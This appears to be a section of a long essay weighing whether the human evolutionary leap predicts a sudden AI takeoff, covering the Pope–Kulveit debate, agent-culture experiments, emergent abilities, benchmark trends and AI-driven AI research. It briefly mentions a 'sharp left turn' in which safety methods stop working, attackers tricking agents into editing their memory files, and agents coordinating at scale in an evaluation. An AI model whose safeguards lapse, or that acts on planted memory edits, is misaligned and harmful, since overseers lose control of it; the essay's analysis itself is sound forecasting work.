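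Vinding develops the cultural objection in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, arguing that people differ from chimpanzees because they have symbolic language and technology that improves over generations. Gaining each of these was a step from nothing to something, which can happen only once. A better theory of biology would improve on the present one, but by less than the first theory improved on having none. These gains also came long after the human line split from the chimpanzees'. The first *Homo sapiens* could probably have learned physics, but there was nobody to teach them.

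A chimpanzee and a modern scientist therefore differ far more than their brains do. A comparable improvement in one machine's "brain" would not by itself have comparable effects. Vinding also quotes Hanson's reply to the claim that future machines will be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond a goldfish's. Hanson says that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they cannot think abstractly at all, while people can, and already have sciences of the mind that apply to many possible kinds of mind.

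Vinding uses chess to question the idea that all human ability lies within a narrow range that AI will cross quickly. A beginner has an Elo rating of about 300, the highest human rating is 2,882, and perfect play might score about 3,600. By that estimate, the best human is much closer to perfect play than to a beginner, and computers took more than four decades to get from beating novices to beating the world champion. But Elo ratings measure players' results rather than their understanding, and chess has a limit on how well it can be played, which science may not have. AlphaGo's rapid rise also shows that AI can cross the human range much faster in another game, Go.

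Yudkowsky worked through the cultural objection in 2013, arguing both sides. He accepts that no single brain invented nuclear weapons, and that the more credit we give to writing or to the number of people, the less we can give to better brains. But he argues that these causes depend on one another, since chimpanzees that could pass skills directly from brain to brain would probably still never understand linear algebra.

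He then asks how much of the benefit of sharing knowledge humans have already gained. People pass on what they know slowly and incompletely, by talking and writing, while AI systems could copy entire skills, so humans might be only 1% of the way past the threshold. But the first 1% could be worth more than the remaining 99%, because going from accumulating no knowledge to accumulating a little changes what is possible at all. Yudkowsky's best answer is to ask why, if the benefit came all at once, the printing press apparently brought larger gains than speech or writing had.

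Printing is a good example, but it supports only part of his case. It shows that better sharing of knowledge can keep bringing gains long after the first threshold. These gains, however, took centuries and came through whole societies, which is closer to what Hanson expects of AI. The cultural account therefore leaves room for AI to bring enormous growth, but it undermines the use of chimpanzees as evidence that one improved system could leap ahead alone.

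### Learning that dies with the learner

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human evolution should have no bearing on forecasts about AI. A "sharp left turn" is a scenario in which an AI suddenly becomes capable in many fields while the methods that kept it safe stop working. Proponents of this idea often point out that evolution produced brains, which then gained abilities far faster than evolution could have supplied them. They expect AI training to produce something similar.

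Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues that humans leapt ahead because culture partly fixed an inefficiency peculiar to evolution. Animals learn throughout their lives but pass on only their genes, so what they learned is lost when they die. Human culture saves some of this learning. A brain that makes two small adjustments a second for 20 years makes about 1.26 billion. Even if culture preserves only one in 10,000 of these, that is about 126,000 per generation, whereas natural selection adjusts the genes once. Pope concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

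The figure is very rough. It treats one adjustment in one brain as worth at least as much as a generation of selection across a whole population, and the one in 10,000 is an assumption. If culture had always changed that fast, it would be hard to explain why tools changed so little in our species' first 200,000 years. But Pope's argument requires only a very large difference in speed, and there clearly has been one over the last few thousand years.

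He argues that AI training involves no comparable waste. Developers put most of their computation into training one large model, rather than running millions of short-lived learners and keeping only a slight change in their starting design. They start each new model from scratch, but saving the earlier learning would not help much because each leading model uses much more computation than the last. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used about 11% as much as the newest one (1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on). Researchers have also tried methods that, like evolution, put one learning process inside another. One of these used 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner process, and later work got about the same results after removing nearly all of it.

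Pope still thinks a fast takeoff could happen, either because AI systems start doing AI research or because they gather their own data on what they need to learn. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human leap, since neither would suddenly introduce a learning process many thousands of times faster than the one before.

After Pope's essay won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that death does not erase everything an animal has learned. Parents teach their young or let them watch. They also pass on useful microbes, chemical signals and changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. About 10% of the neurons in two areas of the monkey cortex are mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey does something and when it sees another do the same. Kulveit takes these as evidence of a wide channel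 for learning by imitation. He asks why evolution would have left such a channel mostly unused if passing on more learning was so valuable.

Mirror neurons are weaker evidence than he suggests, because monkeys have them but rarely imitate. His list of other channels is sound, and Pope accepted it but replied that the channels were already carrying as much as they could. They give each generation a fixed advantage over what its genes provide.

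A small model shows what Pope means. Suppose each generation discovers an amount *L* and keeps a fraction *f* of what the previous generation knew, so that

*K*(next) = *f* × *K*(now) + *L*

Knowledge then settles at *L* / (1 − *f*), where *L* is what one generation can discover and *f* is the fraction of knowledge kept from one generation to the next. Animals that keep half end up with twice *L*, those that keep 90% with ten times *L*, and those that keep 99% with a hundred times *L*. If they lose nothing, knowledge keeps growing. A species could therefore pass on a fair amount of its knowledge for millions of years without accumulating much.

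Kulveit answered that animals stop passing on more learning because the drawbacks outweigh the benefits for them, not because the channels for passing it on are full. He proposed instead that once each person passes an idea or custom to more than one other on average, ideas can vary and compete without any change in genes. Culture then becomes a second evolutionary search, which runs across many brains at once and survives the death of any of them. In his account, this search found fire, symbolic communication and trade, and people later evolved to learn more because there was more worth learning. The amount of learning parents passed on could be as much a result of the leap as its cause.

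He illustrates the difference by imagining that the first piece of culture is a spell of exactly 128 bits, about as much information as 16 typed characters, and that anyone who repeats it correctly gains a 50% advantage in reproduction. Apes might easily learn and pass on a string that long, but there are about 3 × 10^38 possible strings, and they don't know the right one. When somebody stumbles on it, everything changes within a few generations, even though nobody has become better at copying. If human culture began this way, the leap was more sudden and less predictable than Pope's account allows.

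One commenter argued that only symbolic language can carry general knowledge about the world, so the other channels don't matter. Kulveit thought this supported his own view, because he sees language as more like a modem, which lets an old telephone line carry far more, than like a larger supply of data. Apes can learn signs, so he suspects that a signing system could have taken hold among wild apes if someone had introduced it. It probably would not have got very far, since no ape in the sign-language projects developed grammar.

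Pope replied that his argument only requires waste to be one of several necessary conditions for the leap. Kulveit objected that this makes the claim safer but less informative, since almost anything, including the energy in firewood, could count as an unused resource.

Kulveit is right that the mechanism is uncertain. Researchers still disagree about whether copying, language, social life or something else came first, and Pope's conclusion depends on knowing this. But the same uncertainty is a problem for anyone who cites human evolution in support of a fast takeoff, because being unable to rule out a repeat is not a reason to expect one. Pope's argument does succeed against the claim that AI will advance abruptly because learning inside a system will suddenly stop being limited by a slow outer process, as happened in evolution.

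### Learning without new human data

Kulveit also doubted that AI training is as efficient as Pope supposes. Someone could explain a new idea to GPT-4, the leading language model of early 2023, and it would retain none of the explanation in the next conversation. If AI systems wasted much of what they could learn, a large gain might still be possible.

Other commenters suggested it could take the form of AI learning from its own work. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned board games by playing against itself and became better than any human within days. People can also improve without outside help, as a group of mathematicians would if they were locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. The language models of 2023 learned mainly from text that people had written, and training them repeatedly on their own output soon stopped helping. If a developer removed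 that limit, AI might keep making discoveries without human help, much as culture freed human learning from the limits of a single life.

Another suggestion was that AI could have its own "boost from culture" even though its training data already contain so much human culture. A student who learns to judge sources and plan a course of study gets far more out of the same library. An AI that passed a similar threshold of understanding could suddenly benefit from everything people have written, which is far more than early humans had to learn from.

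These proposals face objections unrelated to evolution. One commenter replied that learning without human data is only one of many possible improvements, and that nobody had explained why it should arrive suddenly. A system that learns from its own attempts also needs a way to tell which were good. That is easy in chess and fairly easy in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, but much harder in politics or history.

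Experiments take time as well. Suppose a researcher needs a week to design an experiment with a 50% chance of success, and an AI needs an hour to design one with a 75% chance. If each experiment then takes three weeks to run, the researcher finishes in 28 days and the AI in about 21. Even with its higher success rate, the AI makes progress only about twice as fast as the researcher, although it designs experiments more than a hundred times as fast.

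### A predicted third transition

Bretas, Yamazaki and Iriki, neuroscientists in Japan, extend the human story to AI in a different way. In *Phase transitions of brain evolution that produced human language and beyond*, they propose that our ancestors' brain capacity went through two phase changes. The first was the appearance of the primate cortex, which gained new areas as it grew. In the second, a process they call triadic niche construction replaced natural selection as the main cause of change.

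Iriki and Taoka (2012), in *Triadic (ecological, neural, cognitive) niche construction*, explain this process as a loop. Larger brains with new areas let hominins make tools and change their surroundings, and their brains and mental abilities developed further in response to the demands of those new surroundings. Bretas and colleagues think this loop took hominin brains past the capacity needed for language. By extrapolation, they predict that the current rapid growth of AI may bring a third phase change, which would raise human mental capacities to a threshold for a new kind of language.

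The prediction is about what AI will do to people, not about machine takeoff. According to *Adapting Into the Future*, a report from the Association for Psychological Science, Atsushi Iriki presented it to an audience as a speculative hypothesis. That description is fair, because the loop resembles other proposed feedbacks between brains and culture and is at least as hard to date. Two earlier transitions with different causes also give little basis for extrapolating to a third.

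The predicted change would be hard to recognise even if it had begun. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* argues that people's cooperation with AI and their dependence on it for information would be necessary but not sufficient signs of a new kind of system. Language reorganised how memory, perception and social reasoning work together. To show a comparable transition, researchers would need evidence that people and machines together had become a new centre of thought and control, and heavy use of chatbots doesn't establish that.

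### What follows from each account

The human case suggests different things about AI depending on what caused the gap.

| If the gap came mainly from | Then AI |
|---|---|
| More neurons of the usual kind | Might gain a great deal from an ordinary increase in size |
| One late change in design, such as Merge | Might leap when a developer finds a missing component |
| Many small changes in design | Would improve in steps, though perhaps quickly |
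| More energy for the brain | Would improve as computing power grows, provided that larger systems are already useful |
| Rivalry and cooperation | Might keep improving by dealing with other AI systems |
| Accurate copying of accumulated knowledge | Has already had much of the gain from human text, but might gain again by adding to that knowledge itself |

Only the first two rows give much support to the original argument. The second gives less if the missing component was the ability to combine words into sentences, because language models already have an equivalent and so have already made that leap. The last row could support either side. A system that starts with accumulated human knowledge can't repeat the step from no culture to culture, but millions of copies that share every discovery might build on that knowledge faster than people can.

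Because all of these changes happened together in one lineage, we can't compare a species that had only the larger brain with one that had only the culture. We also can't infer from our own existence how easily such a lineage arises. Yudkowsky points out that nobody is there to notice on planets where intelligence failed to evolve. We would find ourselves on a planet with intelligent life whether its evolution was likely or a one-in-a-billion accident.

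There is also no agreed way to convert evolutionary time into engineering time. Two million years is short compared with the history of mammals, but it is about 80,000 human generations. The fossil record does not show whether the equivalent for AI is one training run, 80,000 of them or a decade of research. Even a perfect explanation of the human leap might show that machines could make a similar leap without showing whether it would take a week or 20 years.

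The later part of human history offers more than one case, however. After our species had gone some 290,000 years without farming, people in several parts of the world began farming independently within a few thousand years of one another. No new kind of brain had appeared in each of those places. A changed climate and a large stock of inherited knowledge were apparently enough for people who already had the ability. This is better evidence that existing minds can start a new kind of growth than any comparison between humans and chimpanzees provides.

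## Whether AI systems show signs of a comparable change

People started farming without any new kind of brain. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect AI to advance in a similar way. They predict that the next leap will come from billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps, using tools and acting on what they find. They reject the idea of a single machine that improves itself until it far exceeds everyone.

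They base this on history, arguing that every earlier leap created a larger social unit that was cleverer than its members. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let knowledge build up over generations, and institutions could plan further ahead than anyone in them. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy. Language models learned from the writing people produced along the way, and agents can now copy themselves, divide a task and combine the results.

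The weakest part of this history is the claim about primates. Evans and colleagues say that primate intelligence rose with group size, not habitat difficulty, but DeCasien's team found that diet predicted brain size and group size did not. The argument is stronger for writing and institutions, which clearly increased what populations could do. The argument also doesn't rule out a sudden leap by one actor. A company that ran a million cooperating copies of one model would have a society of agents, but outsiders might struggle to tell it from a single very capable machine.

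### Debate inside a single model

Evans and colleagues rely on an experiment by Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their working before they answer. Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to the ordinary models most closely related to them. They then used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to look for signs of conversation in the working, such as a question followed by an answer or a clash between two points of view.

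After adjusting for text length, questions with answers were 35 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than in its ordinary counterpart's, and changes of perspective were 21 points more common. The differences for QwQ-32B were 46 and 38 points. DeepSeek-R1 also produced more of this internal debate on harder problems.

To test whether the debate helps, Kim and colleagues altered a smaller model that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. They used a method that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each tending to respond to one kind of text. They chose a feature that responds to words of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations, and strengthened or weakened it while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. One puzzle was to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be done with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

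| Surprise feature | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Weakened | 23.8% |
| Unchanged | 27.1% |
| Strengthened | 54.8% |

Strengthening the surprise feature doubled accuracy, which is good evidence that the feature affects reasoning, but the evidence that conversation was responsible is weaker. When Kim and colleagues strengthened randomly chosen conversational features, the gain was only about 4 percentage points larger than for non-conversational ones. Weakening the surprise feature made the model's working much less like a conversation but lowered accuracy by only 3 points. Surprise may help mainly by interrupting a bad line of reasoning. With the feature strengthened, the model checked its results nearly six more times per puzzle.

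Kim and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the same kind of puzzle, rewarding it only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and its written reasoning came to include more questions and disagreements. Models first trained on dialogues learned faster than models first trained on monologues about the same problems. After 40 training steps, Qwen models had reached 38% accuracy if they started with dialogues and 28% if they started with monologues. For a Llama model of similar size, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. But a Qwen model without this initial training eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues.

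Evans and colleagues write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models. This claim goes further than their experiments support, because the interventions used small models and simple tasks. The voices in a model's reasoning also draw on the same knowledge, whereas people in a group can tell one another things the others don't know. The study therefore supports a link between self-questioning and accuracy but does not show that a society of agents would outperform one good agent.

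### Models as a way of passing on culture

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that people should stop thinking of large models as intelligent agents. They compare them to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A language model summarises an enormous body of text, much as a market price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know while leaving out nearly all the detail. Someone who asks a model for help with a cover letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

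James Evans co-wrote this article and the two papers above, and all three treat language models as products of human culture. But Farrell and colleagues think imitation is useful only if somebody innovates. They think people and animals can explore the world, revise their beliefs and set themselves new goals, that large models cannot, and that making the models larger will not change this.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested agents in small text worlds with invented names and hidden rules, so that they could not simply recall the answers. With no information, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored an average of 2.21 out of 5 on its first attempt at a world. When it could keep the history of its attempts, it averaged 4.57 over its fifth to eighth attempts. The agent had worked out rules it had not been given by acting and observing the results.

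Farrell and colleagues are still right about where most of a model's knowledge comes from. Their comparison with print also shows that a technology can transform what a society can do without being intelligent itself.

### Copying, memory and selection

Whether AI could have its own version of cumulative culture depends partly on which human limits apply to it.

| | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
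| Copying a skill | Each learner rebuilds it from words and examples | Exact, if the skill is in the model or in a file |
| Memory after a task | Lasts until the person forgets or dies | Disappears unless something saves it |
| Communication | Mostly speech and reading | Whole files, or the whole model |
| Selection among ideas | People copy those who succeed | Cheap where a computer can check the result |

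The clearest difference between AI systems and humans is that AI systems can be copied. In the models of human culture described earlier, a skill with many steps dies out unless learners master nearly every step, a limit that does not apply to copying a file. Copying is also much faster than speech. Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that speech carries about 39 bits a second in a range of languages. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters. If each takes one byte, a connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer them in about nine minutes, while sending the same data at the speed of speech would take over 4,000 years.

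A model's parameters usually do not change while people use it. An agent keeps what it learns during a task in its context window, the limited amount of text that the model can take into account at once. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) describes how agents built with the OpenClaw software keep a memory between sessions. Each agent has a file that describes its character and another that summarises its history. It loads both whenever it starts up, and it can edit them. This memory works with any language model, but the agent often has to shorten the history to leave room for its work. An attacker can also change how the agent behaves by tricking it into editing the files.

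Lewis studied about 290,000 posts from the first twelve days of Moltbook, a social network for such agents. Some agents had adapted a practice of Islamic scholars, who judge a saying of the Prophet partly by the chain of people who passed it on. The agents proposed similar chains to check whether a memory or a piece of shared software was genuine. This is sensible, but the agents were drawing on human culture more than adding to it.

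Selecting among ideas remains difficult for both AI and people, and exact copying preserves bad ideas just as well as good ones. An agent can quickly find out whether a program runs, but not whether an economic policy works. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so asking a thousand of them may be little better than asking one.

### Conventions and invented languages

Researchers have run several experiments to look for the beginnings of culture in groups of language-model agents. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 agents at random and asked both members of each pair to choose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five games but did not know that it belonged to a group.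 With three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one letter by the fifteenth round, and groups of 200 reached agreement about as quickly.

The groups also developed preferences that their members did not have. Choosing between Q and M, agents using one Llama model initially chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance. By their third game, their reactions to earlier successes and failures had raised that share to 56.3%, and groups usually settled on M.

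Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always chose the other letter. Below a critical share of the group, these agents had only a limited effect, but above it the whole group switched to their letter. That share ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter, compared with about 25% in experiments with people.

The switch resembles a phase change in what a group agrees on, but once everyone has settled on M, the group is no better at anything except choosing the same letter. A simple mathematical model of agents that remember and repeat names also reproduces the general pattern, so reaching agreement doesn't require much intelligence.

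Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might have identified the game from their training data and reproduced its expected outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models responded as if they were playing against a single partner. Always repeating the first successful choice would be a good strategy in that case, but in a group it would leave different pairs stuck on different letters. A memorised result also would not explain why a committed minority can overturn an agreement. These are good replies, although prior knowledge could still affect how the agents respond to each game.

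It is harder to show that groups of agents get better over generations. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment in which Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents play a game about donating resources. After each generation, the more successful half survived and gave advice to newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those based on GPT-4o and did not reliably rise with Gemini 1.5. But newcomers may have become more or less cooperative regardless of who survived. To find out, researchers need a comparison group in which success doesn't affect survival.

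In *TerraLingua* (2026), AI agents gather energy on a grid, reproduce, die, and write texts that others can still use after the writer dies. Some groups developed norms of cooperation, divided work and built on earlier texts. Since the underlying models never changed, any lasting growth had to be in what the agents wrote. However, an AI observer helped identify these patterns, and a text that has been built on many times is not necessarily more useful than the first version.

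*GlossoGen* (2026) reports that agents invented languages and passed some of them on to new agents, including agents based on weaker models that could not have built the languages alone. This meets part of the definition of cumulative culture. But stronger models created the languages, so the result shows that weaker models can learn from stronger ones. It does not show that a succession of agents can go beyond what any one of them could invent.

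Agents can also organise themselves outside experiments on culture. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in an evaluation had coordinated on a large scale.

### Whether later generations do better

A more direct test is to have a series of agents work on the same problem and see whether the later ones do better. *Language and Experience* (2025) did this with simulated players of ten video games over ten generations, with each player leaving a message for the next. Scores rose over the generations in every game that the first players had not already mastered, though in two games some later players did worse than earlier ones. One of these games had two good strategies, but a message could describe only one, which discouraged later players from trying the other.

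Liu compared such a chain with a single agent. In each of 56 worlds, an agent plays a "life" that ends when it succeeds, runs out of moves or breaks a hidden rule. Each life starts from a different position, so memorising a route doesn't help. In the chain, eight agents each play one life and leave a note of at most 300 characters. The single agent plays all eight lives and keeps its whole history.

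The chains improved, but more slowly than the single agent. For four of the six models tested, the eighth agent in a chain did about as well as the single agent did in its fourth life. For the other two, the eighth agent matched the single agent's second or third life.

To find out what caused the loss, Liu ran two more kinds of chain. In one, each agent still received a short note, but its writer could read the record of every earlier life. In the other, each agent received the full record and no note. The table gives the scores in lives five to eight for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, on the ten worlds where its chains fell furthest behind.

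| What each new life starts with | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A note based on the last note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note based on the record of all earlier lives | 3.47 |
| The full record of earlier lives | 4.29 |
| Everything, because the same agent continues | 4.24 |

The ordinary chain scored 2.59 points lower than the single agent. Summarising earlier summaries accounts for 1.82 of those points, and fitting the full record into a short note accounts for another 0.82. Replacing one agent with another made almost no difference. Liu chose the ten worlds for their large losses, so the gap in the table is larger than usual. Across all 56 worlds, the gap was 0.64 points, and giving writers the full record recovered 0.39 points.

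The main problem was that GPT-6.1 Sol rarely added rules missing from its earlier notes. The next note kept a correctly stated rule 89% of the time, but added a missing one only 14% of the time. Some rules become clear only after several lives, so a writer who had seen only one could not work them out. The writer also left out observations that would matter later, because their importance was not yet clear.

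The losses were almost zero in worlds that the single agent solved within two lives, and largest in worlds that it took longer to solve or never solved. Stronger models therefore had trouble in different worlds from weaker ones. If this also holds outside these small worlds, better models will pass on easy discoveries without difficulty but still lose unfinished ones.

AI developers can prevent the loss of knowledge in a way foragers couldn't, by saving everything and letting each successor read it. In Liu's test, a new agent that read the full record did as well as one that had gone through the recorded events itself, whereas a person can't become an expert kayak-maker just by reading a diary. Passing on knowledge this way will get harder when a project's record is too long for the context window.

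The chains did much better than an agent with one life and no note, but worse than an agent with eight lives. Only the first comparison matters for people, because they have one life each. An AI system can keep going, so a chain of agents must also outperform a single agent with many lives to show that it can go beyond any individual, and none of these experiments has shown this.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

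Even without a culture of their own, AI systems might gain abilities abruptly as developers make them larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) lists tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when accuracy rose sharply.

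Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a task has ten steps and earns credit only if all of them are right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task 11% of the time (0.8^10 is 0.11). At 90% it completes 35% of tasks, and at 99% it completes 90%. Steady improvement at each step therefore produces a steep rise in the score. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

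For many purposes, the steep curve is the one that matters. A program with one wrong line may be useless, so a model may suddenly become worth using even though its underlying skill has grown smoothly. Forecasters should measure the underlying skill while recognizing that the jump in usefulness is real.

Later work suggests that scoring alone does not explain some jumps. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text. On some tasks, models of different sizes performed no better than chance until their prediction error fell below about the same value, and then they improved. This happened even when the scoring gave partial credit. Evidence of this kind would identify a phase change in human history.

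Chance can also make progress look sudden. Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained many copies of small models, changing only the random starting values. On some tasks, the copies either learned the skill or failed, with few in between, and larger models were more likely to succeed. The probability of success rose gradually with size, but a developer who trained one model of each size might see a jump. This is hard to check in the largest models, where it matters most, because developers usually can't afford to train them many times.

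### A steady index and an abrupt benchmark

Broad measures of AI show fast progress but no recent jump. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into its Capabilities Index. The following scores for leading models come from its article *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
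| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Epoch found that the best score had grown about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. The rate has stayed close to that since, so the change was a sustained increase in the growth rate. It began in the year the first reasoning models appeared. But an index that averages many abilities can rise steadily even when some of them improve suddenly.

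AI models improved quickly in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions. People can solve all of the puzzles. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best of the leading models scored 0.5% when the test was released in March. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

Part of this abruptness comes from the percentage scale, which compresses differences near 0% and 100%. Researchers often use log-odds instead, which are the natural logarithm of the proportion right divided by the proportion wrong. On this scale, the three scores are −5.3, −0.8 and 0.5. The best score rose by about 1.1 a month between March and July, and about 1.0 a month between July and September. Three results from different models can't establish a trend, and log-odds are only one scale, but the figures are consistent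 with rapid, steady improvement.

GPT-6 Astra's result also depended on the software around the model. It scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the context window. Better handling of memory can evidently raise performance a great deal without any change in the model. AI could therefore gain ability abruptly through a sudden improvement in memory, much as people did more with the same brains once they could write things down.

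### Computing power and better methods

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) attributed most of the improvement in language models between 2012 and 2023 to developers using more computing power, rather than to better methods. They estimated that better methods had halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, but that developers had increased the computing power they used even faster.

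The two contributions are hard to separate. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, noted that Ho's figures imply a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from better methods. When they tested the main innovations in small experiments and added estimates for others, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. Much of the difference came from the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Its advantage over an earlier design grows with computing power.

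Suppose a new design is no more efficient than the old one in a small experiment, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in computing power. With a million times as much computing power, it is 64 times as efficient as the old one. Someone who tested the design early would have wrongly dismissed it, and someone who credited the whole improvement to hardware would have overlooked the design's contribution.

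Energy and learning may have interacted in a similar way in hominins. The example also supports Ngo's point that a method discovered after computing power has become plentiful can bring a large gain at once.

Reasoning models show that a change in method can improve a model without making it larger. DeepSeek-R1 has the same number of parameters as its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, but received further training. It also writes more before it answers, so part of its advantage comes from using more computation for each question.

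### AI that works on AI

Progress could also speed up if AI did more of the research that improves AI. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People supervise this work, and Anthropic based the percentages on ratings by its own models.

Even if the figure is accurate, the remaining work limits how much it can speed up research. If AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast as people, and the rest takes as long as before, then research speeds up by a factor of

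1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

If *s* is 26%, research becomes at most 1.35 times as fast, however quickly the AI works. The limit rises to 5 times if *s* is 80% and 20 times if it is 95%. The last few tasks that still need people can therefore greatly limit the speedup, as can experiments that have to wait for computing power. The formula assumes that tasks are done one after another and that the amount of research stays the same, but in practice researchers can use the time they save to try more ideas.

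Faster research leads to runaway growth only if each improvement makes further improvement easy enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In Yudkowsky's formula for self-improvement, this requires *p* to be above 1. If the easiest discoveries come first, *p* might be lower for AI research, or fall over time.

Epoch's index shows no clear sign of runaway growth so far. The best score rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, close to the rate since 2024. But developers had presumably done much of the research behind GPT-6 Astra before AI took on a large share of that work. Any effect of the increase that Anthropic reports would appear mainly in later models.
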